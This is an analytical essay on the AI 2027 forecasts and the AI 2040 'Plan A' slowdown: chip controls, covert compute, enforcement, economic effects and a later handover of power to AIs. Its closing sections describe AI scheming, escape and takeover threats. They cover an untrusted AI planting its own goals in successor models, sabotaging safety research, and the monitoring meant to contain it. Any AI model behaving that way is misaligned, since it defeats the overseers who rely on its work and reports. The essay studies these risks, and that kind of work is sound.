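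Halstead, the third forecaster, gives a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All three now forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not make these forecasts wrong.

### How the predictions for 2025 and 2026 did

AI 2027 includes enough numerical predictions to check against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored each measurable prediction by how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning the same pace and 0.5 meaning half as fast. They averaged the scores within categories such as compute and revenue, then across categories, and got about 65% of the scenario's pace. A plain average of all fifteen predictions gives 75%, but they thought this gave too much weight to compute, which seven of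 the predictions concern.

The individual results vary a lot:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |

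Most of AI 2027's descriptive predictions held up, including coding agents that behave more like employees and assistants that book things online but struggle to attract users. Some were easy to make, and its authors admit that one passage, on how companies train their models to follow written principles, was already true at publication.

In AI 2027, the surge from automated coding to superintelligence begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progress leading up to it would take about 32 months, so the surge would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow down, and allowing for that gave a surge from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

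Later data put progress closer to the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75% of that pace in a July 2026 note, and the August update gives a range of 70–90%. The update also grades the scenario's events for 2026. It rates the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", as very close and the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", as mostly wrong. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged its AI projects or made a heavy push for compute. The scenario had China six months behind, which was close to the actual gap of roughly seven. In the scenario, OpenBrain is by then secure against criminal hackers and insiders, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against current AI agents. By Lifland and colleagues' own measure, the largest error was about public concern over AI, which did not rise in the survey they had chosen. They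 suspect they chose a poor survey.

Outside assessments are rougher. A reader who had reviewed the scenario on a blog in November 2025 commented under the February grades that their own figure would have been 75–80%. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a joint post by the research group Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, analyses an AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025, which helps to track a broader "AI 2027 worldview". Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, against an actual 81%, and their forecast of AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. AI 2027 erred in the same directions, with too high a forecast for the test and a slightly low one for revenue.

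Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, told the *Guardian* that AI would need far more practical skill for anything like *AI 2027* to happen, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. Evidence from 2026 counts against the first point, at least for coding. The inertia argument is stronger for hospitals and courts than for OpenBrain, because the scenario's decisive events happen inside that company's data centres before most of society has changed much.

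The grades so far cover only the build-up, where AI 2027 projected several trends well, though events have lagged behind its forecast. They do not yet test whether a company would hand its security to a model it has some suspicions about, or whether that model would have goals like Agent-4's.

### The dispute over the timelines model

The original forecast of superhuman coders relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of coding task an AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found that this horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The forecasters extended the curve and allowed for it to keep steepening.

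The forecast date depends heavily on how much steeper the curve is. If an AI can do one-hour tasks and full automation requires tasks of about 2,000 hours, a working year, the AI needs eleven doublings, which take 44 months at four months each. If each doulbing instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the eleven take about 27 months. At that rate, even an infinite number of doublings would take 40 months, so the curve reaches tasks of unlimited length on a fixed date. A forecast that assumes this kind of acceleration will therefore give an early date almost regardless of how hard full automation turns out to be.

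In the August update, Lifland and colleagues accept much of this. They say the method has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon full automation requires, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people strongly disagree about the acceleration. They had also published a graph whose curve did not come from the model, and corrected it in December 2025. The error also affects the grading, because METR's measurements are moving at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory the model did produce, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve readers first saw.

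They reply that the date no longer depends on this one method. They now also estimate it from coding uplift and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods give similar answers. Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs without working out the results first, and he takes the agreement as some reason for confidence. The agreement would be better evidence if different people had made the guesses. The authors concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs. Lifland's record shows the value of distrusting the model. In April 2025 it gave December 2028 for superhuman coders, but he chose 2030 to allow for unknown errors, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to correct.

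### Ten steps at 80%

Even a perfect timelines model would leave the problem of conjunction, the loss of probability with each added detail. The slowdown branch up to the committee's vote can be written as ten steps:

1. Companies keep scaling up their compute.
2. AI automates coding.
3. China steals a leading model.
4. The best models stop reasoning in readable English.
5. AI automates the rest of AI research.
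6. The resulting system is misaligned.
7. Its developer notices.
8. A whistleblower tells the press.
9. The government sets up a committee.
10. The committee votes to slow down.

If each step in AI 2027's story has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have, the chance that the first three all happen is 51%. It falls to 33% for five steps and 11% for ten. Even at 90% per step, the chance that all ten happen is only 35%. These percentages are made up, but anyone who finds each event convincing should still expect the story as a whole to be wrong.

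Defenders reply that the scenario is one path out of many, and that several others lead to the same outcome. The 11% is the chance of this exact sequence. AIs could end up able to seize control without any theft, whistleblower or committee. If that outcome requires only steps 2, 5 and 6, plus a company that trusts the system with its security, the same 80% chance for each gives 41% overall, and other routes would add to it. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their position to that of a chess beginner, who can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure the grandmaster will win.

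I would not lean on the chess comparison too far, since it assumes that the AI is playing against us.

 Whether it would be is step 6, which is among the most disputed steps on the list.

The specimen reply also has a cost. If the theft and the committee are only illustrations, the authors can't claim much credit when illustrations of that kind come true, and readers need to know which steps carry the argument. One remedy is to write more specimens. The AI Futures Project published another in January 2026, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

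### Does the genre make one future look fixed?

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks the harm comes from how such stories are read. In Programmable Mutter's *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, he describes a genre, with *AI 2027* as a fine example, that interprets the present in light of a definite future. In that future, strong AI arrives and either the machines master us or we master them, so present concerns matter only if they make one of those outcomes more likely. Farrell objects that nobody can see the future of AI, because innovation doesn't follow a known sequence like the technology tree in a computer game.

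Farrell calls thought experiments "moderately disciplined guesswork" that can help people think about unknowns. He objects when important policymakers treat one strain of them as settled and stop looking at other futures, because this stunts democratic debate about people's choices. The psychologist Gary Marcus was blunter, calling *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to Antena 3.

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend the scenario by noting that they wrote two endings, offered prizes for rival scenarios, and asked people to say where the story first goes wrong. They deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and write that they hope what they depict does not happen. They also argue that vague claims about the future are harder to check and so harder to dispute. The grading supports that argument, because their numerical forecasts let anyone see that they were wrong about China's government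 and too optimistic about a coding test. It also weakens Farrell's broadest claim, since some aspects of AI progress did turn out to be predictable a year ahead.

Farrell's worry about readers is harder to answer because authors don't control what people take from a story. Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview while talking about an AI arms race with China. The authors meant the race as a warning, but a politician can just as easily read it as a reason to speed up AI development.

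The two endings are also similar. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in one and April 2028 in the other, and in both, AIs end up making the decisions that matter. By contrast, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a plateau scenario, in which AI hits technical limits and people turn to smaller, cheaper models suited to their own languages and communities. Progress in 2026 has made that scenario look unlikely, but people could also choose a slower future, and *AI 2027* has no ending in which they do.

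## How does AI 2040's Plan A delay superintelligence until 2040?

Plan A slows AI development by controlling chips. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, so governments that know where the chips are can check how companies use them. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to such controls in 2029, about a year before AI would have taken over AI research. Their companies then build more capable systems under inspection for five years, pause for roughly five more once the systems match the best human experts, and resume in 2040, around the time of the handover.

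### The first year

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 American election, and the following year the new president proposes to China that they end the race together. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario as it stood in October, explains that China agrees because its leaders already fear mass unemployment, AI that nobody controls, and what the United States might do to them if it built superintelligence first.

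Neither government trusts the other, so they start with crude but easily checked measures. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers, including chip factories, publish their big purchases and sales. Analysts in many countries compare the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. Both governments also stop all new training runs. Companies can keep running existing models for customers (inference), and each side fits devices in the other's data centres to check that nobody is training anything new. By the end of 2029, most of the world has joined the arrangement, which becomes the Consortium.

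Nobody has finished building these devices. Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that they would take one or two years. The first round of hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo.

New chips are the easiest to control. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design them, and only a few factories can make them, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. The factories that make the most advanced chips all need machines from a single Dutch company. The two governments tell chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, and put auditors in the factories to make sure they do.

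### How many chips could a cheat hide?

Chips that companies bought before the deal are harder to find. The search begins with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia announced in 2022.) Within a year it reaches every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Sales records fail to account for about 1% of compute, mostly because smugglers kept no list of customers or owners had retired the chips. Satellite images of data centres reveal half the missing compute, and both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

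Hamamoto reads that as leaving about 0.5% of existing chips untraced. Alexander cites a more cautious figure of 1.5%, from the scenario's supplement on covert projects. The governments then move the chips they have found into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors can monitor them.

*AI 2040* assumes that China has hidden as much compute as it can and is using it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that China would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with so little compute. In the branch that follows a covert Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and AI research uses about half of them, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth of what legitimate researchers have.

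Larsen estimates that progress becomes six times slower for each tenfold cut in compute. At that rate, a two-hundredfold cut would stretch one year of progress to roughly 60 years, or to about 18 years at the low end of his range. The real delay would be shorter, because no single company starts with all the world's research chips and the covert project could copy some of the public projects' algorithms.

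The answer also depends on how much computing power one project can hide. If the whole 1.5% ended up in a single project, it would have 3 million H100-equivalents, and the same calculation gives about 15 years, or less than seven at the low end. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain. Later in the story, reliable lie detectors, which nobody has invented yet, make it very hard to keep such a project secret.

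### Public research and a rising ceiling

Training resumes in 2030, and companies must do almost all their research in public. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes how far this would go in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Roughly, everyone can see anything that any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that a researcher can run. Customers' data stays private, as do a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and make the model work. Even the company's own researchers can't see the weights.

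Cotra had just spent months gathering information from AI companies for a public report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact their answers. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. If research were public, outsiders could find problems nobody had thought to ask about and check whether a company was following the rules. A company would also find it much harder to build a secret loyalty into an AI that governments and armies rely on.

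The Consortium sets a capability ceiling, an agreed upper limit on how capable AI systems may be, and the United States and China raise it together and at the same rate. Regulators want companies to improve their models mainly by using more compute rather than by finding better algorithms, because regulators can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it has spread. Because the algorithms are public and progress is slower, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. AI 2040 favours this outcome because it makes it harder for one company or government to use AI to dominate everyone else.

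Cotra likes the idea but calls it a very tall order. The government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects the world will probably have to settle for outside auditing of the kind METR is developing, though this would make it harder to know whether people can trust the AIs.

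A reader who commented on the scenario had the opposite worry, that publishing research is dangerous. If someone discovered an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, controlling the big data centres would no longer prevent it, and under Plan A the whole world could read about the algorithm. The reader would rather restrict AI research to people with security clearances, much as the American government restricts what experts can publish about military radar. Kokotajlo, replying for the AI Futures Project, said this would have some benefits but would probably leave the public less able to judge the risks, besides the usual harms of restricting speech. He is open to such restrictions if governments ever have the will to impose them. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm. Each could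 run it in secret, and neither could be sure the other wasn't.

How serious this problem is depends on how likely such a discovery is. A commenter in the discussion of Zvi's post argues that there have been few large leaps that work with far less compute than the leading projects use. This is somewhat reassuring, but the plan also gives millions of capable AIs ten years to look for such a leap.

### Who decides what is too dangerous?

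AI 2040 illustrates the process with an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning after its release. The research is public, so people around the world notice. China's regulators see no problem, but American regulators are alarmed because they test a model's safety before release, and a model that keeps learning could acquire new abilities afterwards. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining, threats and shouting on both sides, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

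*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this episode shows a major gap in Plan A. The plan explains in detail how each country could monitor the other's compute and destroy it, but barely explains how they would settle disputes without going that far. Governments sign agreements largely to avoid settling everything by threats. The critique also suggests that the gap may be no accident, since any voting rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China.

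Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He also argued that a loose arrangement in which everybody can see the research would be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true for the world as a whole, but it doesn't answer the critic's question of why either government would sign. Its leaders would have to accept the concrete danger of giving a rival power over their economy to reduce a danger from AI that would look diffuse and uncertain to them.

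The same critic objects to the surveillance that the plan makes possible. People use AI for almost everything in this scenario, and nearly all of it runs in monitored data centres, so a government could read most of what they ask AIs to do. The plan protects some private use, but the strongest protection, under which companies keep no record of a conversation, covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. The limit for compute without any such protection is a million times larger. People couldn't easily avoid the surveillance by running their own AI, because the plan also bans new advanced models that anyone can download.

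Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be worse if the race continued, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. He added that Plan A would still work fairly well with much more private use and without the ban on downloads. A commenter objected that for every version of the plan that shares power widely, there is a similar version that leaves more of it with the governments in charge, and that those governments would prefer the second. Kokotajlo's concession shows that the privacy rules could be much stronger, but it gives governments no reason to choose the stronger ones.

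### The stop in 2035

In 2035 AI equals or surpasses the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops raising the limit on AI capabilities. AI 2040 sets the limit there because, it argues, people can still get useful work out of such AIs without fully trusting them. The AIs run under safeguards that would not contain a superintelligence. Their data centres are guarded, with outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to humans.

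During the pause, huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment. If they don't solve it, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely, though AI 2040 expresses doubt that the deal would last for many decades. Waiting too long is also risky because chips and algorithms keep improving, and one day an ordinary university might have enough computing power to train a dangerous AI. Neither government could then be sure that it had found every computer capable of doing so.

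### Mutually assured compute destruction

More data centres would make any later race faster, as Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, as AI 2040 estimates, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

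Plan A enforces the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country puts its new data centres where its rival can easily destroy them, so a country that breaks the deal loses the chips it gained while the deal lasted. American companies build in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese companies build in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving coded permission from the rival country. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would withhold permission and destroy the Mongolian sites, and the United States would do the same to the Chinese sites in Canada. Both would be left with roughly the compute they had before the deal, ideally without any deaths.

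Davidson doubts it would work this smoothly. If an intelligence explosion takes days, inspectors have to notice it within hours, even though the cheat may have millions of expert-level AIs looking for ways to fool them. The cheat could also have troops ready to defend its data centres and copy its best models elsewhere before losing them.

Davidson worries most about whether leaders would go through with bombing a cheating country's data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because the other would retaliate. Here that same fear would stop a country from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres too. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, these make up most of the economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips,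 and companies would fight far harder against this. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs bomb the data centres without human approval, which would hand them one of the plan's most important decisions years before 2040.

The critic who found half the deal missing adds that nuclear deterrence relies on radar, which clearly shows a missile launch, while the evidence of an intelligence explosion might be the judgment of a divided panel of experts. A country might also trigger the destruction for another reason, such as its economy depending less on AI chips than its rival's.

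Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. This would leave less compute for a sudden race and be easier to reverse, since building data centres is easier than persuading people to destroy them. But better algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than chips do. Limiting compute also makes it harder for companies to use large models that reason in readable English, rather than smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with algorithms.

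The objection matters most to people who think the present race might turn out all right. Someone who is 99% sure the race will end in extinction loses little if a failed deal makes the explosion faster. But if someone puts the risk at only 10% because they expect a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion altogether, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avert. However, researchers in 2035 would have had several more years to study alignment than researchers in 2030.

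### A slowdown with very fast growth

Plan A slows the growth of AI's abilities, while the economy grows faster than any in history. Hamamoto reports real American growth of about 50% in 2032, compared with the usual 3% or so, and 80,000 Hours gives about 85% for 2032–33. The countries agree that their economies may at most double each year. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

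Most people lose their jobs. AIs and robots do about 20% of work, measured by economic value, in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. In the October version of the scenario, 52% of Americans have jobs in 2033 and 17% in 2038. The figure in the July interview was lower, at 8% by 2036–37.

Under Plan A, the American government replaces workers' wages with a citizen's dividend, funded by charging companies for permits to run robots and compute. In the October version, every adult gets $45,000 in 2032, about $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040, all in 2025 dollars. Alexander's introduction instead gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, but Buying Into the Singularity, a podcast interview with Larsen and Dean, also has $1 million rising to $10 million by 2040. People outside the United States get far less, an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. AI 2040 describes this gap as unfair,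 but as a concession to political reality.

Paying the first year's dividend to about 270 million American adults would cost roughly $12 trillion, around two-fifths of current US GDP. The scenario allows the United States 80 million robots in 2032, and a robot permit costs about $200,000. Selling that many permits would raise $16 trillion, enough to cover the dividend, but only if robots are worth the permit price to their owners.

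Growth this fast would quickly upset the balance between countries. Alexander imagines that the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, so the ratio of American to Chinese output rises by 25% a year (2.5 / 2 = 1.25). If the two economies started equal, the American one would be nearly twice the size of China's after three years and about nine times the size after ten. To prevent this, the countries confine AI-run industry to special zones that they all monitor, and they limit how fast they build robots and chips. They also agree to divide compute and robots so that the United States has 35%, China 20% and everyone else 45%.

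According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, seriously doubts that 50% growth in one year is realistic and points out that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. A reader of Zvi's post who works on introducing AI into companies said that legal liability, purchasing rules and slow-moving organisations hold companies back, and that better AI doesn't remove these obstacles. Zvi also finds the forecast too optimistic, but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. This is right about the chip controls, which don't depend on growth, but less clearly right about the politics, because the plan relies on the dividend to keep voters content while most of them lose their jobs.

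### What the authors assume, and why China might agree

AI 2040 assumes that the US makes wise choices, but it argues that China would agree to a deal. China shares American fears about AI, and because it is losing the race, a deal that guarantees it a near tie would improve its position.

Kokotajlo compares the deal to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, in which the leading power also accepted limits. He thinks both countries have a stronger reason to accept limits on AI, because a country's own AIs, unlike its nuclear weapons, might turn on it. He told Rodriguez and Cox that in practice the deal would look more like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact and plan together, while their governments kept spying on each other.

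*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would see itself as losing. The United States is perhaps eight months ahead in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else, and may not believe that eight months could be decisive. Kokotajlo conceded that his argument becomes much weaker if China catches up or doesn't recognise the danger of being a few months behind. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because whoever is falling behind has more to gain from one. But both governments might believe they are winning, in which case neither would want a deal.

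The terms could also be a problem. One commenter whom Zvi quotes thinks that China might accept equality with the United States in AI, but not a treaty that makes it permanently second, as a 35–20 split appears to. Davidson worries instead that Plan A gives China too much. China's share of compute would rise from 8% before the deal to 20%, and it would get every American algorithm. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is now. Zvi expects terms that both sides could accept to be hard to find, but notes that many peace treaties looked impossible until the day they were signed.

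Plan A also needs other people to agree to it. Another commenter couldn't imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason was that Canada is easy for the United States to attack. A reader of the announcement asked why an American president who believed AI was this dangerous would leave it to private companies. The government has legal powers to take over the companies, and doing so would be popular and easy to explain, but *AI 2040* has no branch in which it does.

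Many of these objections stem from a disagreement about whether superintelligence is coming soon. Zvi agrees that nobody should adopt Plan A if it isn't. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure whether it is, and suggests that both camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Zvi likes this in theory but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, because people have ignored many such warning signs before.

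### Plans B, C and D

AI 2040 compares Plan A with other options the United States might choose in 2029. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme to increase its own lead, and spends the extra time on safety. Under Plan C, the leading American company uses part of its lead to slow down for at least a month, without any new regulation. Under Plan D, companies race through the intelligence explosion at almost full speed and spend a small share of their resources, at least 1%, on safety.

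Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029, and five of the authors estimated how likely each plan is to happen. Hamamoto collects the figures:

| | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
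| **Plan B** | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| **Plan C** | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| **Plan D** | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The extra time allows for far more safety research. Lifland expects about a million researcher-years of it under Plan A and 200 under Plan D. He has little confidence in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is much better than the other three plans.

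The authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D, and from 70% to 81% under Plan A. Plan A therefore raises that chance by at least 60 percentage points if Kokotajlo is right about Plan D, but by at most 26 if Greenblatt is. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt has more reason to worry about Plan A's drawbacks, such as surveillance and the loss of America's lead.

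### Since July 2026

The United States and China have not made a deal of this kind. According to Semafor, China's top diplomat said in June, shortly before the scenario came out, that Beijing was speeding up its work to set up a global organisation for AI cooperation.

*AI 2040* puts the international deal before any serious American regulation. In August the AI Futures Project reconsidered that order and suggested that it may be better for the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and algorithms, so slower progress in the United States would slow them down too. One of the group's options is to let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old.

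Support for a slowdown has also grown inside the industry. In late July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI research, and in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Later that month Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee that the leading companies spend about half their compute on AI research and development. He proposed cutting this to around 10%, which would slow the race and leave more compute for customers and safety research.

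## What is handed over in 2040, and how would anyone know the AIs are fit for it?

At the end of Plan A, AIs get the final say over the use of force, and human governments keep ordinary policy. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten for himself and not for the AI Futures Project, calls the first the sovereignty layer, which covers nuclear weapons and whatever else could overthrow the constitutional order. He calls the second the policy layer, which covers the day-to-day decisions of a president or a Chinese leader. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary of the scenario, describes a wider transfer that includes control of society's infrastructure as well as the military.

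Alexander's example is a leader who attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch for no reason. The AI that controls the missiles refuses to launch them. The leader stays in office and can still propose a budget or dismiss a minister, but can't start a nuclear war alone.

At present, the main obstacle to such an order is that other people have to carry it out, and they may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that advanced AI could replace all of them with systems loyal to one person. An AI that can refuse such an order restores a check that automation would otherwise remove.

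In Kokotajlo's terms, giving AIs the missiles is a trust handover, because the AIs could then turn the weapons on the people who gave them control. The decision handover is meant to be much narrower, covering only the decisions in the sovereignty layer.

### What else could the AIs refuse?

An unprovoked launch is the easiest case, since almost everyone would want the AI to refuse. But if the president says enemy missiles are already in the air, the AI has to judge whether the radar is right, and whether to retaliate even if it is. If the president sends police robots to clear a square full of protesters, this could be routine policing or the start of a coup, depending on whether the last election was fair. The country may be bitterly divided over that.

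Ordinary legislation can also affect the sovereignty layer. A parliament could use its control of the budget to cut off electricity to the data centres where the AIs run, or ban the main opposition party by a normal vote. If the AIs decide which layer such a law belongs to, humans control only as much policy as the AIs allow, but a determined leader can call almost anything policy if humans make that decision.

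A two-key system, in which a launch needs both a human order and an AI's consent, could limit the AIs' power. The AIs could then prevent a war but never start one. However, Alexander also wants them to guard against countries breaking or cheating on the deal, and a veto over launches wouldn't stop a government that was secretly building superintelligence. The AIs would have to find the project and shut it down, which takes much more power than refusing an order.

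Deciding who may change the AIs is a further problem. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a reader's digest of the scenario's supplement on alignment, the supplement's best guess is that AIs should be corrigible. This means that they generally follow instructions that come through the proper channel, such as a political institution, and don't resist people who try to modify or oversee them. If the president alone is the proper channel, a president whose order the AI refuses can have it retrained and then repeat the order. Forbidding anyone to retrain the AI would prevent this, but it would also leave nobody able to correct the AI's mistakes.

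Retraining could require broader consent, from the legislature and the courts, or from both countries. The AI's refusal would then be as secure as that rule. Humans would have to write the rule, possibly their most important constitutional clause ever, before the handover.

Alexander leaves open how far AIs should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity, or search for moral truths on their own, which people would debate during the pause. An AI built only to obey its government would have little basis for refusing a president's orders, while one that acted on its own moral conclusions might refuse many orders besides nuclear launches. Alexander expects that countries will either give their AIs different values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and that the AIs will settle any conflicts by bargaining that humans can't follow.

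This bargaining and the AIs' competence would both make the boundary between the layers harder to maintain. Replying to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's writers said that the AIs might by then be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all the remaining problems, and that people should mostly be handing over to them. Humans could keep all their formal power over policy but use it less each year. According to Zvi, both the scenario's writers and Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, would prefer a slower handover than the one it describes.

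### A higher standard for superintelligence

The AIs that take over the sovereignty layer are about as capable as the best human experts. Evidence that these AIs are trustworthy isn't enough to justify building superintelligence, and Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why alignment could get worse as AIs improve. More capable AIs pursue goals more independently and are better at keeping up a deception. They also have more options that never came up in training, and they may draw stranger conclusions from their training.

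For example, testers can check whether an expert-level AI would leak a password by building a realistic situation in which it could, but they can't build a realistic test of what an AI would do with a weapon that only a superintelligence could invent. They also couldn't confine a superintelligence while they learned more.

So people need an alignment method, and good reason to expect it to keep working on systems far beyond the ones they tested. In the scenario, the intelligence explosion starts soon after the handover in 2040, but Alexander says this is only for narrative flow. He thinks people should wait if the AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure.

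By then, the AIs do most of the judging of whether the method is ready, and according to ITmedia's summary, AIs also check each new generation. So before 2040, humans have to establish both that the AIs won't misuse the missiles and that they will build their successors carefully and competently.

### What would make an AI safe to defer to?

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of *AI 2040*, sets two broad conditions for deferring to AIs in his Redwood Research essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* Deferring here means letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The first condition is that the AIs are not scheming against people. The second is that they are good enough at the work, including work whose results nobody can easily check. They need wisdom as well as technical skill, because a loyal AI with poor judgement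 could push ahead too fast and build a successor that isn't loyal.

The AIs don't have to be perfect at the start. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a range of starting points from which each generation makes the next more aligned, wiser and more competent. Suppose an AI has 100 flaws, and each new generation removes half of the flaws it inherits and adds ten of its own. The count falls to 60, then 40, then 30, and settles at about 20. If each generation removes only 5% and still adds ten, the count rises towards 200.

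Unlike the other flaws in this example, a hidden wish for power is something an AI would try to pass on. Greenblatt therefore treats scheming separately and, for most of the essay, assumes that somebody has already ruled it out.

Greenblatt would defer to the least capable AIs that can do the job, since they are easier to oversee and less likely to be schemers. Smarter AIs might work 500 times as fast as people rather than 20 times, but this would save little time if people had already spent months making sure deferring was safe. Plan A caps AIs at the level of top experts, which fits this advice.

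Greenblatt thinks that, with a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over rivals. This estimate assumes a good start and doesn't measure how likely one is. It is also unclear how much extra work each generation will need to stay safe. Greenblatt thinks it could be negligible or ten times the work of making the AIs more capable. A company with a rival one month behind wouldn't have time for that much extra work, but the countries in Plan A would, provided their deal held.

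Both the essay and the alignment roadmap mainly address a rushed handover. The roadmap is a very rough draft, written for Plan C, in which a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months. Its authors concede that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of following it. Plan A would allow far more time, and the scenario writer who answered the comment said that the extra time was most of the answer. Many people would work with roughly human-level AIs for many years, and the writer hopes they would make progress. The writer also agreed that making AIs philosophically competent may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

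### Useful work from AIs that nobody fully trusts

The evidence for a handover has to come largely from AIs that people don't yet trust. During the pause, companies would keep these AIs in secure data centres, where people and other AIs monitor them. These measures could stop the untrusted AIs from escaping but can't make them try hard.

According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the roadmap ranks the main ways a misaligned AI could cause disaster before a handover. The worst is that the AI plants its own goals in the next model, the second is that it sabotages safety research, and escape is only fourth. In the first two cases, the AI stays in the data centre and appears to do its job. Sabotage could convince people that a dangerous AI was safe, or leave them with so little evidence that they had to gamble.

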